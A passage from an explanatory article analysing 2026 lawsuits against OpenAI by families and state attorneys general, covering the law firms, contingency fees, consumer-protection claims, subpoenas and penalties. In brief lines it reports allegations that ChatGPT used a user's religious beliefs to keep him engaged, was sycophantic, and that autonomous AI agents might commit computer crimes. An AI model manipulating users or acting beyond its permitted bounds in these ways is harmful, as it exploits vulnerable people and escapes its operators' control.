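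Edelson PC's suits over the school shooting in British Columbia raise many of the same questions. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the province's government also sued OpenAI in September. These cases may depend on different facts, though. If records showed that OpenAI's staff had noticed an attacker's account beforehand, the company could no longer say it had no way of knowing.

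### Tech Justice Law and McKool Smith

The four suits that Tech Justice Law filed on 14 October look more like the earlier ones. Tech Justice Law, Meetali Jain's organisation, brought Hill's and Works's cases with Radu Lelutiu, a principal at McKool Smith, and Habib's case with Bergman. The fourth plaintiff is James Gates.

According to Tech Justice Law (2026), Hill longed to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Hill's account resembles that of the San Francisco patient who believed she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. This makes her claim more plausible, but grief alone can make people feel that the dead are present, so OpenAI can point to grief as another possible cause.

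McKool Smith's patent experience could be useful. Patent lawyers often question engineers about how software works and explain it to a jury, and the ChatGPT plaintiffs need to do the same to prove that a safer design was feasible.

The October announcement also lists invasion of privacy among the claims. Winters has a privacy claim too, over the use of his religious beliefs to keep him engaged. A person can suffer a loss of privacy without becoming ill, so these claims could survive even if a judge excluded the plaintiffs' psychiatric experts, though the damages would probably be much smaller.

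A day earlier, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data, Bernard and Hendrix report. Claims of this kind suit a class action better than claims over psychosis or suicide.

### The states and their private lawyers

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company and Altman of deceiving users about ChatGPT's risks, especially to children. Keller Postman is the state's outside counsel, according to the firm's *Florida files first in the nation lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

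Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. Seven have Republican attorneys general: West Virginia, Nebraska, Montana, Kansas, Iowa, Idaho and Arkansas. The eighth, Arizona, does not, Newsroom America reported. The blog that counted 80 suits also lists one by Pennsylvania against OpenAI, but the complaint it links to is against Character.AI.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The shared firm is probably Kibler Fowler & Cave LLP. In a letter of 29 April, *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), Iowa's chief deputy attorney general asked permission to hire that firm to investigate and possibly sue OpenAI. The letter covers only Iowa, so it doesn't prove that the firm represents the other seven states.

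Iowa proposed a contingency fee and left the percentage to a separate agreement. The office said that competitive procurement was not feasible because the claims were new and complex and the case would need extensive resources.

Other contracts give an idea of the usual fee. Edelson PC helped Minnesota and Utah bring cases against TikTok, typically for 20%, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*. In the same article, Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, describes an office small enough to fit in a corner of one floor, though he doesn't appear to be discussing OpenAI. A small state may be unable to bring such a case without an outside firm.

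The objection is that a government lawyer should seek a fair result, not the largest payment. California's district attorneys made this argument in a dispute over lead paint, according to slides by Gibson Dunn (2026), a firm that defends companies. California's supreme court allowed contingency fees in that case in 2010, provided that government lawyers kept control of it. The private lawyers' 17% fee would have been almost $200 million on the original $1.15 billion award. The case later settled for $305 million, which would make the fee about $52 million at the same rate.

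These arrangements also allow the same firm to work on both public and private suits. Platkin says he founded his firm to represent both individuals and governments, and Edelson PC already represents both. A firm can use what it learns in one kind of case to prepare for the other, within the limits of confidentiality orders.

### What a state can claim

The eight states are suing mainly under their consumer protection laws, which puts them in a different position from a family in several ways.

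| | A family | A state |
|---|---|---|
| Main accusation | ChatGPT injured a particular person | OpenAI misled consumers |
| Proof that ChatGPT caused an illness or death | Required | Generally not required |
| Access to records before suing | Mostly the user's own | Can demand the company's |
| Arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms | May apply | Generally doesn't bind the state |
| Money | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Civil penalties and restitution |

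On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers advertising, engagement, health data, sycophancy and the treatment of minors and older people. The Raines had to sue before they could demand such records.

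The free speech defence is also weaker against the states, because OpenAI wrote its own safety claims and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The company can still argue that a word like "safe" is too vague to be false, so the states need specific statements that consumers relied on. They cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which is specific, but few parents would have chosen ChatGPT because of it. The app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ are better evidence, because parents do use those.

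States can also sue over a risk before it has injured anyone. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints include concerns about autonomous AI agents committing computer crimes, and that Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents. A family whose son died after talking to ChatGPT would have no basis for suing over such agents.

Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $50,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $500 million. Judges rarely impose penalties near the maximum, and Meta settled for a small fraction of the $1.4 trillion it had mentioned. The states also want OpenAI to delete user data and accept limits on testing advanced models.

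Florida went further on 28 September, when Uthmeier asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing new models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). To justify the order, he would have to connect future models to an immediate danger, but most of the injuries in these suits involve models that people have already used.

OpenAI says it has strong protections for teenagers, including ChatGPT for Teens, a version it introduced in August. It also wants states to write rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted Altman telling Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). A jury in a punitive damages case might also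 hear that quotation, though Altman could reasonably say that people accept some harm from cars and medicines too.
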